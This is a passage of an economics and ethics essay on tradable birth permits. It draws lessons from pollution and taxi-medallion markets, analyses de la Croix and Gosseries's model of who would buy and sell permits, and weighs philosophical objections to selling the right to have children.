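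Trading reduced the cost by at least 15% and perhaps as much as 90%, compared with various kinds of conventional regulation. The range is wide partly because nobody knows which rules Congress would have passed instead. Choices (2005), an American magazine of agricultural economics, reported a saving of 30–50%, or up to $1 billion a year.

This market nearly met the assumptions behind the four-couple example. Officials did not have to approve each sale, as they had in an American scheme of the 1970s, where the cost and delay of approval discouraged trade. Meters measured emissions continuously, and owners faced a fine of $2,000 for every ton they emitted without a permit, so almost all of them complied. They could also keep unused permits for later years, which provided more than half of the total saving.

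The market in SO2 permits had nearly disappeared by 2010, after court decisions and new regulations made the permits almost irrelevant. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) write in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that "what the government gives, the government can take away". Someone planning to use a birth permit in fifteen years would have good reason to worry that the same could happen to it.

Unstable prices have been the main problem in the European Union's carbon market, which opened in 2005. A permit to emit a ton of carbon dioxide cost about €8 that January and more than €30 by early 2006. The price then halved in a week when it emerged that governments had issued about 4% more permits than firms needed for their 2005 emissions. In 2007 it reached zero, because firms could not save surplus permits for the next stage of the scheme. It recovered to more than €20 in 2008 and then spent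 several years between €5 and €10.

The price has since been much higher, but no steadier. It passed €100 in February 2023 (Young, 2023, *EU ETS reaches record highs*) and fell to around €53 a year later (Table.Media, 2024, *European carbon price on the decline*). In the first eight months of 2026 it ranged from €63 to €94. RiEnergia (2026) attributes the swings mainly to politics. Several governments called for price limits or a temporary suspension of the market, and investment funds sold heavily.

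The sharpest price rise was in southern California, where firms traded permits to emit nitrogen oxides. During the electricity crisis of 2000–2001, some power stations had to run far more than usual and needed extra permits, but the rules had not allowed anyone to save them for later. The price rose from at most $1,000 a ton to more than $60,000, and the authorities temporarily suspended the scheme for those power stations.

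The European market also shows how other policies interact with a cap. If a government subsidises wind power, power stations need fewer permits, the permit price falls, and other firms buy the permits and emit more. Total emissions stay the same unless the cap is loose enough that firms leave permits unused. A cap on births would have the same effect. Free contraception would help people avoid unwanted births, but it would also make permits cheaper, and other couples would use them. Total births would fall only if some permits went unused.

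In several fisheries, trading has concentrated ownership. A company with a large boat can catch extra fish at little additional cost, so it can outbid the owner of a small boat, who may sell the quota and stop fishing. Trading saves money partly because fewer boats catch the same number of fish, but this can harm fishing villages.

Borrowing to buy a permit is risky because the permit's price can collapse, as it did for New York taxis. The city limits the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to have a medallion, which owners can sell. A medallion is valuable because of its scarcity rent, the extra income a licence yields only because the cap keeps licences scarce. Companies such as Uber brought in thousands of cars that needed no medallion. The average medallion price fell 94%, from $1.32 million in 2014 to $79,106 in May 2021, according to Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be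 Good News for All NYC Transportation* (2022).

Many drivers still owed money on medallions they had bought at the old prices. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 as medallions lost their value (Khalifeh, *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*, 2026). The city set up a task force after newspapers reported alleged misconduct by sellers and lenders (NYU Marron Institute, *Report of the Taxi Medallion Task Force*, 2020). Medallions now sell for around $100,000, and one investment firm, MarbleGate, owns more than 2,000 of them (Nessen and Khalifeh, *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare*, 2026).

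An investment firm could buy 2,000 permits to have children, far more than any family could use, and wait for the price to rise. A government could forbid this by letting only would-be parents hold permits. The market would then have fewer buyers and sellers, so permits would be harder to trade at short notice.

### Why births are harder to trade

Couples often do not know whether they will have a child next year, whereas power stations know roughly how much coal they will burn. Cain used a survey analysis by Bumpass and Westoff, which found that 40% of births in poor American families in the early 1960s were unwanted, twice the proportion for all families. Anomaly cites official figures from half a century later showing that about half of American pregnancies were unplanned. Many people would therefore start looking for a permit only after a pregnancy had begun, with less than nine months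 to find one. A seller who knew this could charge them a great deal. What should happen if they failed to get a permit is partly a question of enforcement. But a market in which many buyers have a deadline they did not choose is unlikely to work as smoothly as the four-couple example.

Couples who plan carefully face a different risk, because they may buy a permit and then be unable to conceive. Suppose couple B pays $25,000 and tries for a third child for three years without success, by which time permits sell for only $10,000. B has lost $15,000. If B instead waits for a pregnancy before buying, the price may have risen beyond what B can pay. A government could promise to buy back unused permits at the original price, but taxpayers would then bear the loss.

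People who sell child permits can make worse mistakes than firms that sell pollution permits. A power station that sells too many can buy more the following year, and its owners lose only money. If couple C sells a permit at age 25 and wants a second child at 38, the price may be too high or it may be too late to conceive. Caplan thinks that even well-informed people tend to undervalue children, because they overestimate how much effort good parenting takes. If he is right, some couples would sell permits for less than the child would have been worth to them. C and D's prices in the example would then understate what they were giving up, and the real gain from trading would be less than $65,000.

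The long life of a birth permit would help to prevent sudden shortages. If women received their permits at 18 and used them at 30 on average, the stock of unused permits would cover about twelve years of births, so a single year of unusually high demand could hardly cause a price spike like California's. But because people would hold permits for so long, the price would depend on what they expected to happen over the next decade or two. A rumour that the government planned to loosen the cap, or a forecast of falling fertility, could change the price overnight.

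Europe's carbon price shows how much the price of a permit can change. It rose from less than €10 at the end of 2011 to more than €100 in February 2023, then fell by nearly half within a year. If birth permits had followed the same path, a woman who sold hers at 18 at the end of 2011 would have had to pay more than ten times as much to replace it at 29.

A government could limit these swings. California and a group of north-eastern states keep the price of carbon permits within a band by refusing to auction them below a minimum price and releasing extra ones when the price gets very high. For births, officials might sell extra permits to anyone willing to pay $30,000. This would allow more births in some years, but population changes slowly, so a few thousand extra in one year would do little harm. The price ceiling would protect people who needed a permit urgently and discourage investors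 from hoarding permits to resell. But whenever the price reached $30,000, the scheme would work like a tax of that amount on each extra birth, and the government would lose the certainty about numbers that was its main reason for choosing permits over a tax.

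## Would the rich buy the permits and the poor sell them?

Boulding believed that trade in permits would gradually make incomes more equal. This depends on the rich buying and the poor selling. Rich families would then have many children to support, while poor families would have few and would collect money for the permits they sold. Daly agreed, and predicted in 1974 that birth licences would have an "equalizing effect" on income per head.

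If the rich buy permits and the poor sell them, the trade does narrow the gap in income per person. Suppose a rich couple earns $120,000 a year, a poor couple earns $40,000, and each would have two children. The rich family would have $30,000 per person and the poor family $10,000. If the rich couple instead buys a permit from the poor couple for $20,000, the rich couple has three children and the poor couple has one. In the year of the sale, both families have $20,000 per person. In later years the rich family has $24,000 per person and the poor family about $13,300, so the gap is still much smaller than it would have been without the trade.

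De la Croix and Gosseries doubted that the rich would buy permits from the poor. They could see why poor people would have fewer children if each child required a permit, but not why rich people would have more, since the scheme makes children more expensive for them too. For most of the past century or more, richer people have had fewer children than poorer people. If that remained true under the scheme, the rich would have permits left over and the poor would have to buy them.

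Daly's other argument was that everybody would receive the same amount of a new and valuable asset. An equal handout of cash would narrow the relative gap between rich and poor, but a permit brings in money only if its owner sells it instead of using it. A poor couple who receive permits for two children and have two are as poor as they were before. If they want a third, they must pay for a right that used to be free. Lianos likewise expected his world market to send money from rich families and countries to poor ones, but he did not work out who would want to buy permits.

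Part of Boulding's claim could hold even if the rich bought no permits. *Economic dynamics with differential fertility* (2025) describes a result that Chu and Koo proved in 1990 for societies where poorer people have more children. Under certain technical conditions, if the poorest group has fewer children, the long-run distribution of income improves, in the sense that the share of people earning more than any given amount is at least as large as before. The improvement comes from fewer people starting life in poverty, so it does not require anyone to sell a permit. Free contraception that the poorest group wanted and used could have the same effect.

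### Why cheap permits favour the rich

To find out which way the money would go, de la Croix and Gosseries built a model with skilled and unskilled adults, who differ only in their wages. Adults care about how much they consume, how many children they have, and each child's chance of becoming skilled. The model measures their satisfaction as

ln *c* + γ ln(*n*π)

Here *c* is consumption, *n* is the number of children per adult, π is a child's chance of becoming skilled, and γ is the weight parents give to children. Because of the logarithms, each additional child adds less satisfaction than the one before. A child's chance of becoming skilled is proportional to (θ + *e*)<sup>η</sup>, where θ is the schooling every child gets free, *e* is what the parents spend on top of it, and η measures how strongly schooling raises that chance.

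Each child takes up a fixed fraction φ of a parent's working time. Under the scheme, each adult receives permits for *v* children, the government's target, and can trade them at the procreation price *p*. An adult who would earn *w* by working full time can therefore consume

*c* = *w*(1 − φ*n*) − *ne* − *p*(*n* − *v*)

The last term is what an adult pays for extra permits, or receives for spare ones. The price matters even to people who never trade, because anyone who uses a permit gives up the money they could have made by selling it.

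Without the scheme, *p* is zero and unskilled parents have more children because they rely more on free schooling. Skilled parents spend a larger share of their income on each child's education, which makes a big family expensive for them. Lost work does not by itself cause the difference, since a child takes the same fraction of everyone's time. If there were no free schooling, everyone in the model would have the same number of children.

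Parents who spend anything on schooling choose

*n* = (1 − η)γ(*w* + *pv*) / ((1 + γ)(φ*w* + *p* − θ))

The last bracket shows who buys and who sells. Free schooling, θ, works like a discount on each child, and the permit price, *p*, works like a charge. Each is the same number of dollars for everyone, so both matter most to the poor. The poor still have more children than the rich when the permit price is low enough for the discount to outweigh the charge, but they have fewer when the price is high.

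The direction of trade switches at a permit price of θ/(1 − φ*v*), which is slightly above θ because the free allotment of permits also adds to everyone's income. At that price, all parents who spend on schooling want the same number of children whatever they earn, so they have no reason to trade with one another. Poor parents generally buy permits from rich ones if the price is lower, and they sell permits, as Boulding imagined, if it is higher.

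A government that wants to help the poor through trading would therefore do best with a drastic cap, because a cap close to the number of births people already want keeps the permit price low. But a mild cap is much easier to pass, and De la Croix and Gosseries concede that a real scheme would probably start in the range where trading moves money from poor to rich. This is awkward for Daly, who wanted to tighten his limits gradually.

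### What a cap does to wages

A cap affects inequality through earnings as well as permit payments, because parents with fewer children have more time to work. Suppose a skilled adult can earn $60,000 a year, an unskilled adult can earn $20,000, and each child takes 4% of a parent's time.

If everyone would otherwise have three children and a fixed quota allows only two, the skilled adult earns another $2,400 and the unskilled adult another $800, so the gap between their earnings widens by $1,600. De la Croix and Gosseries call this the differential productivity effect. An hour saved from childcare earns more for someone with a higher wage.

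But suppose the skilled adult would have had two children anyway and the unskilled adult four. The average is still three, but the quota changes nothing for the skilled adult, while the unskilled adult gains 8% of a working year, or $1,600. The gap therefore narrows by $1,600 instead of widening by $1,600. This $3,200 difference is the differential fertility effect, which arises because the poor have to cut back more and so gain more working time.

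Trading adds the tradability effect, the money that changes hands for permits. This effect can widen the income gap even when the scheme as a whole narrows it, so a finding that the poor are buying permits does not settle whether the scheme makes incomes more unequal. The model supports neither Tobin's implication that trading such a right inherently increases inequality nor Boulding's opposite assumption.

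### A world market in permits

De la Croix and Gosseries then treated each country as if it were one of the adults in the model, and estimated how 158 countries would behave. They used figures from 1998–2002 for income, education spending and births, counting only children who survived infancy. Their estimates were:

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| η | how strongly schooling pays off | 0.578 |
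| φ | fraction of a parent's time that each child takes | 0.039 |
| θ | free schooling, in dollars | 43.18 |
| γ | weight that parents give to children | 0.107 |

With these values the model accounts for 88% of the variation in education spending between countries but only 50% of the variation in fertility. In countries where a full-time worker produces less than about $1,900 a year, it predicts that parents spend nothing on schooling beyond what is free.

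Without a scheme, the average was 1.38 children per person, or about 2.8 per woman. A mild target of 1.2 per person led to a permit price of $21.44, and a strict target of 1 led to a price of $55.87. Under both targets, the direction in which trading moves money switches at a price of about $45. Trading therefore moves money from poor countries to rich ones under the mild target, and from rich countries to poor ones under the strict target. De la Croix and Gosseries kept this conclusion in the 2009 version.

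The 2006 paper does not give figures for individual countries, but its formulas and estimates are enough to work out what three imaginary ones would do:

| Yearly output of a full-time worker | Children per person, no scheme | Target 1.2, price $21.44 | Target 1, price $55.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2.48 | 1.64 (buys 0.44) | 0.83 (sells 0.17) |
| $5,000 | 1.34 | 1.18 (sells 0.02) | 0.99 (sells 0.01) |
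| $30,000 | 1.09 | 1.07 (sells 0.13) | 1.04 (buys 0.04) |

The purchases and sales in each column do not balance because the world market includes many other countries of different sizes. The poor country pays $9.44 per person for extra permits under the mild target but receives $9.32 per person under the strict target.

The poor country reacts so strongly because a child there takes only $39 worth of a parent's time. A permit price of $55.87 more than doubles the cost of a child. In the rich country, a child takes $1,170 worth of time and the parents spend another $1,500 on schooling, so the permit adds about 2%. (These amounts are on the model's own scale, and only their size relative to income means much. They do not predict what a real permit would cost.)

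The table also answers the objection to Boulding, though not in the way he would have liked. People in the rich country buy permits and have more children than people in the poor one, but slightly fewer than they would have had without the scheme. They buy permits because the free allotment has fallen below the small number of children they already wanted. Even the richest country in the model would never have more than about 1.05 children per person under the strict target. The model therefore does not produce the rich families Boulding described, who have many children and grow poorer as they divide their money.

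### Higher incomes can hide a loss

In the simulation every country gained income from the cap, and poor countries gained most. These gains are a weaker argument for the scheme than they appear, because they come mainly from people spending less time on children and more at work. Output per hour in the model does not depend on population size, so a smaller population brings no cleaner air or cheaper land. If a couple wanted four children and had to stop at two, the figures would include their extra income but not the loss of the children they wanted.

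The size of the gain is also doubtful. De la Croix and Gosseries report gains of less than 0.3% of national income. They describe a child as taking 4% of a parent's time for 25 years, yet their formula for national income divides that time by 25. Without the division, the poorest country in the table above would gain about 8% from the strict target.

A better test is to ask whether parents are more satisfied, which the model's own formula for satisfaction makes possible. The paper does not do this calculation. For the poor and rich countries in the table, the change in parents' satisfaction under each policy is equivalent to the following change in their consumption:

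| Policy | Poor country ($1,000) | Rich country ($30,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 1.2 | −2.3% | no change |
| Tradable permits for 1.2 | −1.9% | +0.01% |
| Fixed quota of 1 | −3.2% | −0.02% |
| Tradable permits for 1 | −3.1% | −0.01% |

The burden falls almost entirely on the poor country. Its parents lose more under the strict target, when they receive money for permits, than under the mild target, when they have to pay. The payment of $9.32 is far too small to make up for having 0.83 children instead of 2.48.

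Under either target, the poor are better off with tradable permits than with a fixed quota, since nobody has to trade and those who do must prefer the result. They gain most from trading under the mild target, even though money then flows from them to the rich. The cap harms the poor, and a ban on trading would make that harm worse. The common complaint that the poor would have to buy permits from the rich is therefore misdirected.

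These losses do not account for any benefits of the cap. If a smaller population prevented famine or saved a fishery, poor countries might gain more from that than they lost. But this would need separate evidence, because a rise in measured income does not show that it happened.

### Do poorer people still have more children?

The model assumes that, without a scheme, people with lower incomes have more children. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2023), in *The economics of fertility*, find that this is still true between the poorest and richest countries. It is largely no longer true within rich countries or among them. Across 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, higher income was associated with lower fertility in the 1970s and early 1980s, but has been associated with higher fertility since 1987.

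One reason is that parents can now pay somebody else to look after their children. When a mother does all the childcare herself, a child costs her more if her wage is higher. A nursery charges her the same whatever she earns, and that fee is a heavier burden on a poor family. In the model, such a fixed fee would have the same effect on births as a higher permit price. It would lower the permit price at which the poor start to sell, perhaps to zero.

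South Korea seems to have passed that point. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026) sorts households into five income groups and finds that richer households had more children in both generations it covers. If a country like this imposed a cap low enough to limit births, the rich would probably buy permits from the start, and Boulding would be right about the direction of trade.

The pattern can differ within one country. In the United States, according to Doepke and colleagues, white women with postgraduate degrees now have more children than those with only a bachelor's degree. Among Black women, fertility still falls as education rises, and the most educated have only about half as many children as the least educated. Trade in cheap permits could therefore move money from poor to rich among Black families, but from rich to poor, or very little either way, among white families. National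 averages would hide this racial difference, which would rightly cause anger in the United States.

Doepke and colleagues report that men usually have more children when their incomes rise for reasons unconnected with their families, which also gives Boulding some support. Money by itself seems to make people want more children, or at least feel able to have them. The rich have often had smaller families because of other things that accompany a high income, such as a wife with a well-paid job.

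For a world market, though, the old pattern between countries matters most, and fertility has fallen a long way since de la Croix and Gosseries collected their figures. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a world average of 2.25 births per woman, or about 1.1 per person, so the mild target of 1.2 would now have no effect. The strict target of 1 would require births to fall by about a tenth, when it once required a fall of more than a quarter. Permits under that cap would therefore probably be cheap, with poor countries doing most of the buying.

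This may not last. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) find in *Terra Incognita* that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. The Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026) reports their conclusion that very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, although it would still be below replacement. The rich would then be the natural buyers of permits everywhere, but they would have no reason to buy any if the cap were set at replacement.

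### Charging people who have few children

In de la Croix and Gosseries's reverse market, which is for countries that want more births, people with fewer children than the target must buy procreation exemptions from people with more. If the target were two children per couple and each exemption cost $10,000, a childless couple would pay $20,000, a couple with four children would receive $20,000, and a couple with two would pay and receive nothing.

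In the model this always moves money from rich to poor, whatever the price, because the poor already have more children and respond more to a reward of the same size. Where richer people have more children, the payments would go the other way. If South Korea adopted exemptions to raise its very low birth rate, poorer households could end up paying richer ones for having larger families. This is a serious problem for the scheme because the countries that most want to raise births are often rich ones where the old link between poverty and large families has weakened.

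Exemptions also reduce spending on education. Parents in the model choose between having more children and spending more on each, and a reward for every birth encourages them to have more. With the estimates for η above, an extra dollar of reward per child leads parents who pay for schooling to spend $1.37 less on each child. They have more children to educate and less time to earn. De la Croix and Gosseries warn that the next generation could be poorer as a result, and that its worst-off members might be worse off than if the government had done nothing. They propose that the state pay for more schooling. That would probably work, but the cost of the policy should then include the cost of the schooling.

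Permits have the opposite effect. Under the strict target, parents in the $1,000 country go from spending nothing on schooling to about $28 per child, on top of the $43 that is free. By the model's formula, this raises each child's chance of becoming skilled by about a third. This is the model's best evidence for Boulding's hope that the poor would gradually become richer, and it does not depend on who buys the permits. Under the mild target, the same parents still spend nothing, and most of the improvement comes in countries already close to the income at which parents start paying for schooling.

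This result seems less reliable for rich countries. Doepke and colleagues note recent work that no longer finds a trade-off there between the number of children and their education, since the law keeps children at school and the state usually pays. The trade-off still seems to matter in poorer countries, where the model predicts the largest change.

### Permits in proportion to past births

The scheme described so far gives every country the same number of permits per person. De la Croix and Gosseries also considered grandfathering, which gives more permits to countries that already have more births. Grandfathering tends to reward the biggest polluters in pollution markets, but in a market for births it rewards poor countries, because they have the highest fertility.

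With a world target of 1 child per person, grandfathering left the permit price almost unchanged at $56.30 but made the gains of poor countries about 50% larger. If every country receives permits for the same fraction of its existing births, the $1,000 country gets permits for about 1.8 children per person instead of 1. Its people still want only 0.86 children at that price, so it can sell more than five times as many permits, for about $53 per person instead of $9. Its parents gain as much satisfaction as they would from consuming 1.4% more, whereas with equal permits they suffered a loss equivalent to consuming 3.1% less. The rich country pays about $14 per person, a negligible amount at its income.

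On these figures, how the permits are first allotted matters far more to the poor than whether people may trade them. Equal shares require the poor country to give up most of its births for very little in return, even though they look fair.

Grandfathering would penalise poor countries that had already brought their birth rates down, because they would receive fewer permits than equally poor neighbours that had not. Governments that expected such a scheme would have a reason to delay family planning until the permits had been handed out. The money from permit sales would also go to governments. A government could sell its permits abroad, spend the proceeds on an airport, and then pressure women to have fewer children, and this would still count as a transfer to the poor in the model.

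De la Croix and Gosseries think grandfathering is much less plausible for individuals than for countries. An 18-year-old woman has no record of past births from which to calculate her share. A government could use the average for women of her income or education, but that would give women different rights to have children according to their social class.

### What the model leaves out

De la Croix and Gosseries assume in their model that everyone obeys the law, can have as many children as they choose, and sees all of them grow up. This excludes infertility, which would matter a lot in either version of the market. Under permits, an infertile couple could sell their whole allotment, which would partly compensate them for their misfortune. Under exemptions, the same couple would have to pay other people for having the children they could not have. A humane government would excuse them, but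 it would then need to examine medical histories to distinguish the infertile from the unwilling.

If bereaved mothers, who are more often poor, had to buy another permit, poor families would lose some of the money they had gained from trading. Migration could also upset the results, because people could move from a country where permits were scarce to one where they were plentiful. In *Procreation, Migration and Tradable Quotas*, Gosseries and De la Croix (2007) discuss tradable quotas for migrants as a separate scheme.

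The comparison with other policies is also incomplete. De la Croix and Gosseries compare tradable permits only with fixed quotas, because they say taxes and family allowances would need a more elaborate model. But their budget formula already describes one kind of tax. If the government charged every parent *p* for each child and gave every adult a refund of *pv*, everyone would have exactly as much money as under the permits, and every result about rich and poor would be the same. So even if the strict target does favour the poor, that is no reason to prefer a market in permits to this tax and refund.

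The model's most important omission is that people with the same income may want very different numbers of children. Boulding's sellers included nuns and maiden aunts, but in the model everyone with the same wage makes the same choice. In a real market, a wealthy couple who never wanted children could sell their permits to a poor couple whose religion encourages large families. Even if the poor as a group were net sellers, this couple might spend years paying for a fourth child.

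## Is it wrong to buy and sell the right to have a child?

Even if every sale moved money from rich to poor, many people would still find a market in procreation permits repugnant. Some object to any limit on births. Others could accept a limit, but not a rule that lets richer people buy the right to have more children. And some think selling the right to have a child is wrong in itself, even between couples with equal incomes. Only the first objection applies to a fixed quota, since it involves no sale and gives the rich no advantage.

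### Is there a right to have as many children as one wants?

In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic human right to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have and when. Philosophers call this freedom procreative liberty. The case for it rests on how much is at stake for the person deciding. A child changes its parents' lives for decades, people who want a child can find no substitute, and pregnancy takes place inside a woman's body.

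These reasons are strongest against forcing a woman to begin or end a pregnancy. They also support a right to a first child more than a right to a sixth, because a childless couple loses more from a refusal than a couple with five children does. Lianos reports that the philosopher Sarah Conly argued in 2016 that people have no fundamental right to as many children as they want. As he understands her, she still rejects enforcing a limit on family size. Those positions are compatible, because the lack of a fundamental right to do something does not justify every way of preventing it. If Conly is right, one objection to a cap disappears, but a government still has to show that the cap does enough good to be worth enforcing.

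Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, argues that a right to procreate, like any other right, ends where exercising it would violate other people's rights or do them direct and significant harm. Lianos thinks overpopulation already does such harm. He admits that his world market in half-child shares would violate a basic human right, but he compares the present generation to a thief who takes corn from a neighbour's barn, and argues that we imprison thieves even though freedom is also a fundamental right. He appeals to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use force against people only to prevent harm to others, and he counts among those others the later generations who would have fewer resources.

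Lianos's own figures weaken the comparison with theft. He estimates that the world could produce $34.6 trillion a year without using nature faster than it recovers, whereas in 2017 it produced about $81 trillion. Within that limit, 7.6 billion people could have about $4,600 each a year, or about 3 billion could have $11,000 each. Either choice would preserve resources for later generations. Their losses depend on total consumption, so a childless couple with a private jet may take far more from them than a poor family with five children. Unlike a law against theft, which punishes people for what they take, a cap on births would restrict the poor family but not the couple.

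Mill's principle also needs a limit, because almost everything people do burdens somebody. Elford (2023), in *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice*, gives the example of Saturday afternoon shoppers, who make the shops more crowded for everyone else, though no one would ban them from shopping. One more child adds about one part in eight billion to the world's population, so the principle supports a cap only if births together do serious damage that milder measures could not prevent. The non-identity problem makes even this hard to establish, since a cap would change who was born to suffer the damage.

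Lianos adds that people do not feel coerced by rules that apply to everyone, such as having to send their children to school, drive on one side of the road or fight in a war. But conscripts often do feel coerced, and they resent it most when other people can buy their way out. In 1863 a man drafted into the Union army could pay $300 to avoid serving, and the draft led to deadly riots in New York. Trading would make a cap on births more like that draft than like a traffic rule, because people could pay to exceed their limit.

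Still, anyone who values procreative liberty has a reason to prefer permits to a fixed quota. In the earlier example of four couples, permits let couple A have a third child, which a quota would forbid, and no couple has to give up a child that the quota would have allowed.

### Should money decide who has a third child?

In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (1970), which briefly discusses permits for births, James Tobin named the unease about money "specific egalitarianism", the view that some scarce goods should be distributed more equally than income. A general egalitarian would make incomes more equal and then let people buy what they like. Tobin wanted some of both. Dimand's 2003 tribute, which has the same title, describes Tobin's programme as giving cash to the poor and distributing goods essential to life equally, outside the market.

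Votes are the clearest example of a right that people hold but may not sell. Tobin remarked that a good graduate student could easily prove that selling votes would benefit both buyers and sellers. The philosopher Debra Satz quotes the remark in her chapter *Noxious Markets* and replies that democracy would lose its legitimacy if people could sell their votes. If the right to have a child is like the right to vote, everyone should receive the same number of permits and nobody should sell any, which amounts to a fixed quota.

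In *The Egalitarian Intuition*, her Boston Review reply to the philosopher Michael Sandel, Satz offers one reason to treat births this way. There is a strong case for allowing a market that greatly increases the supply of something people need, but if the supply is fixed, other ways of sharing it may be better. Unlike a higher price for bread, which encourages farmers to grow more wheat, a higher price for permits cannot create more of them.

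A market can move a fixed supply of permits to the people who want them most. It does this better than equal rations when people's wishes vary widely and their incomes are similar, and worse when most people want about the same number of children and incomes are very unequal. Some people want no children and others want five, which favours a market, but incomes are also very unequal, which favours equal rations.

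Equal allotments remove part of the problem. Under Boulding's scheme, the rich could outbid the poor only for a third or later child. Lianos's allotment is smaller, so couples who could not afford another share would stop at one child while richer neighbours had two or three. A specific egalitarian should find Lianos's scheme much harder to accept.

The usual reply to Tobin is that a ban on sales also denies money to the poor. Such a ban would have left couple D with a right they valued less than the $25,000 they sold it for.

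But D may have sold because they were fairly content with one child, or because they needed money for rent even though they longed for a second. In *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (1998) describes a peasant who sells a kidney to feed his starving family, and argues that necessity in effect coerces him. A ban would cost D $25,000 if they were content with one child. If they sold to pay the rent, it would protect their chance of a second child, but they might lose their home.

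Daly's minimum income would help with the rent and leave D free to choose. A government could also make part of each allotment unsellable, so that no woman could sell her only chance of becoming a mother. With Boulding's numbers, she might have to keep ten of her 22 units, enough for one child, and be free to trade the other twelve. Boulding's nuns would each leave ten units unused, but the government could issue a few more to make up for it.

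The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a society should compensate poor families when a limit on births leaves them with fewer working members. A permit market compensates only the families that sell. A farming couple who wanted five children to help with the harvest but used their permits to have two would receive nothing.

### Does selling permits corrupt parenthood?

Sandel (2013) distinguishes unfairness from corruption, using a market in children as his example. Such a market would be unfair because it would price poorer parents out or leave them with the cheapest children. Buying and selling children would also reduce them to objects and erode the norm that parents love their children unconditionally. Sandel calls this corruption, and he thinks it would remain even if everyone had the same income.

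Sandel makes the same charge against procreation permits. A couple who want an extra child must persuade another couple to give up the chance to have one, and he regards the payment as a bribe. He thinks this is morally not much different from buying a couple's only child after the birth. In his view, parents should not see a child as something they could part with for money. He also wonders whether the purchase would taint the buyers' love for their children, and whether they might want to hide it from the children. He considers a fixed quota odious but does not think it would corrupt parenthood in this way.

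The comparison between buying a permit to have a child and buying a child is too strong. In the Baby M case, which Sandel discusses, Mary Beth Whitehead agreed to bear a child for another couple, then fled to Florida with the baby. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract and compared it to selling a child. Much of what makes the case disturbing is the bond between a mother and a particular baby, which is absent when a couple sells an unused permit.

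People already weigh children against money. A woman who accepts a promotion and decides against a second child has given up a possible child partly for money, yet few would say that she sold one. Sandel could answer that her employer pays her to work, whereas the buyer of a permit pays the seller for the right to have a child. This difference is real, and it probably explains much of the unease about selling permits.

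But a tax on each child, with an equal refund for everyone, could move the same money without anyone selling the right to have a child. If the market corrupts parenthood, the tax should too, unless the damage comes from how people describe the payments. Sandel thinks descriptions matter, because a fine expresses disapproval and a fee does not. A legislature that agreed with him could choose the tax.

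He objects to pollution permits for a different reason, which is that they let countries outsource an obligation, whereas he sees birth permits as a form of bribery. In 1997 he compared emissions trading to letting people pay to litter. He has since softened that view, because everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and it does harm only in excess. He is still troubled that rich countries can pay others to cut emissions and keep their own wasteful habits, which weakens the sense of shared sacrifice.

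Yet the point about shared sacrifice fits births at least as well. If a society limits births for the sake of later generations, a couple who buy permits for a third and fourth child are paying other people to make the sacrifice for them. I think this is a better objection than the one about tainted love, because it doesn't depend on guessing how parents will feel. Its weakness is that the people who make the sacrifice have agreed to it and been paid.

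### May people sell what they may give away?

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that money cannot make a permissible exchange wrong. They defend this principle in *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, a chapter of their book *Markets without Limits*. They argue that selling child pornography is wrong only because nobody should have it. They accept that circumstances can make a sale wrong, as when a shop sells a baseball bat to a customer who says he will kill his girlfriend with it, but they think giving him the bat would be just as wrong.

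The Cato Unbound essay *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* explains how to refute its claim. A critic must find something that people may have, use or exchange for free but not for money, and then show that no change in the design of the market would remove the objection to selling it.

Suppose a woman gives her sister eight units so that the sister can have a third child, as Boulding's scheme allows. If the gift is acceptable, it is hard to see why she may not sell the units for $20,000, since either way she gives up some of her own right to have children. Sandel could reply that only the gift expresses love. Brennan and Jaworski answer that the meaning of money varies between societies. They report that among the Merina of Madagascar, a husband shows his wife disrespect if he fails to pay her after sex.

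They think people should change a custom about money if it does enough harm. Their main example is the ban on selling kidneys, when about 100,000 Americans were waiting for a transplant. A ban on selling birth permits would not cause deaths, so the case for changing the custom is weaker here, though couples like A would go without a child they badly wanted.

Brennan and Jaworski also dispute Sandel's evidence that markets drive out better motives. When daycare centres in Haifa introduced a small fee for collecting children late, more parents came late. Sandel thinks the parents stopped feeling guilty because they were paying for a service. Brennan and Jaworski suggest that parents may have concluded from the low fee that lateness caused little trouble. The dispute matters less for births, because the number of permits limits large families whether or not anyone feels guilty about having one.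 If the guilt disappeared, more people would want permits and the price would rise.

However, Brennan and Jaworski's principle supports trading permits only if the cap on births is justified separately. They agree that it is wrong to buy a stolen iPad, because the thief has no right to sell it. A permit is valuable only because the government forbids births without one. If people have a right to as many children as they want, the government has taken that right from everybody and given part of it back in a form they can sell.

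### Desperate sellers and unequal families

Satz also thinks worries about corruption give little guidance. A religious person can buy a Bible without thinking its price measures its worth, and a paid carer can love the children she looks after. In *Noxious Markets* she judges a market by whether people understand what they are trading, whether some of them are desperate, and whether it does extreme harm to individuals or to their ability to live as equals.

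Many people who sold birth permits would not fully understand what they were selling. Satz says that a long gap between a deal and its consequences makes mistakes more likely, and she doubts that a woman who has never been pregnant can know what she is giving up when she agrees to bear a child for somebody else. An 18-year-old selling a permit is in a similar position. A government could forbid sales by anyone under 30, say, although by then some sellers would have less use for the money.

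A seller might be desperate because she is behind with the rent, and a buyer because she is already pregnant. The seller could end up childless and regret it for the rest of her life, though she is unlikely to end up destitute, since she is paid. If ten of her units could not be sold, she would at least keep the right to have one child.

The danger to equality is harder to remove. Satz's ideal of equal status rules out caste and unequal birthright. If most sellers came from one poor minority, that minority would have fewer children, and later fewer voters, than if nobody had traded, even if every sale were voluntary. A government could prevent this by forbidding sales between groups, but then people's rights would depend on which group they belonged to.

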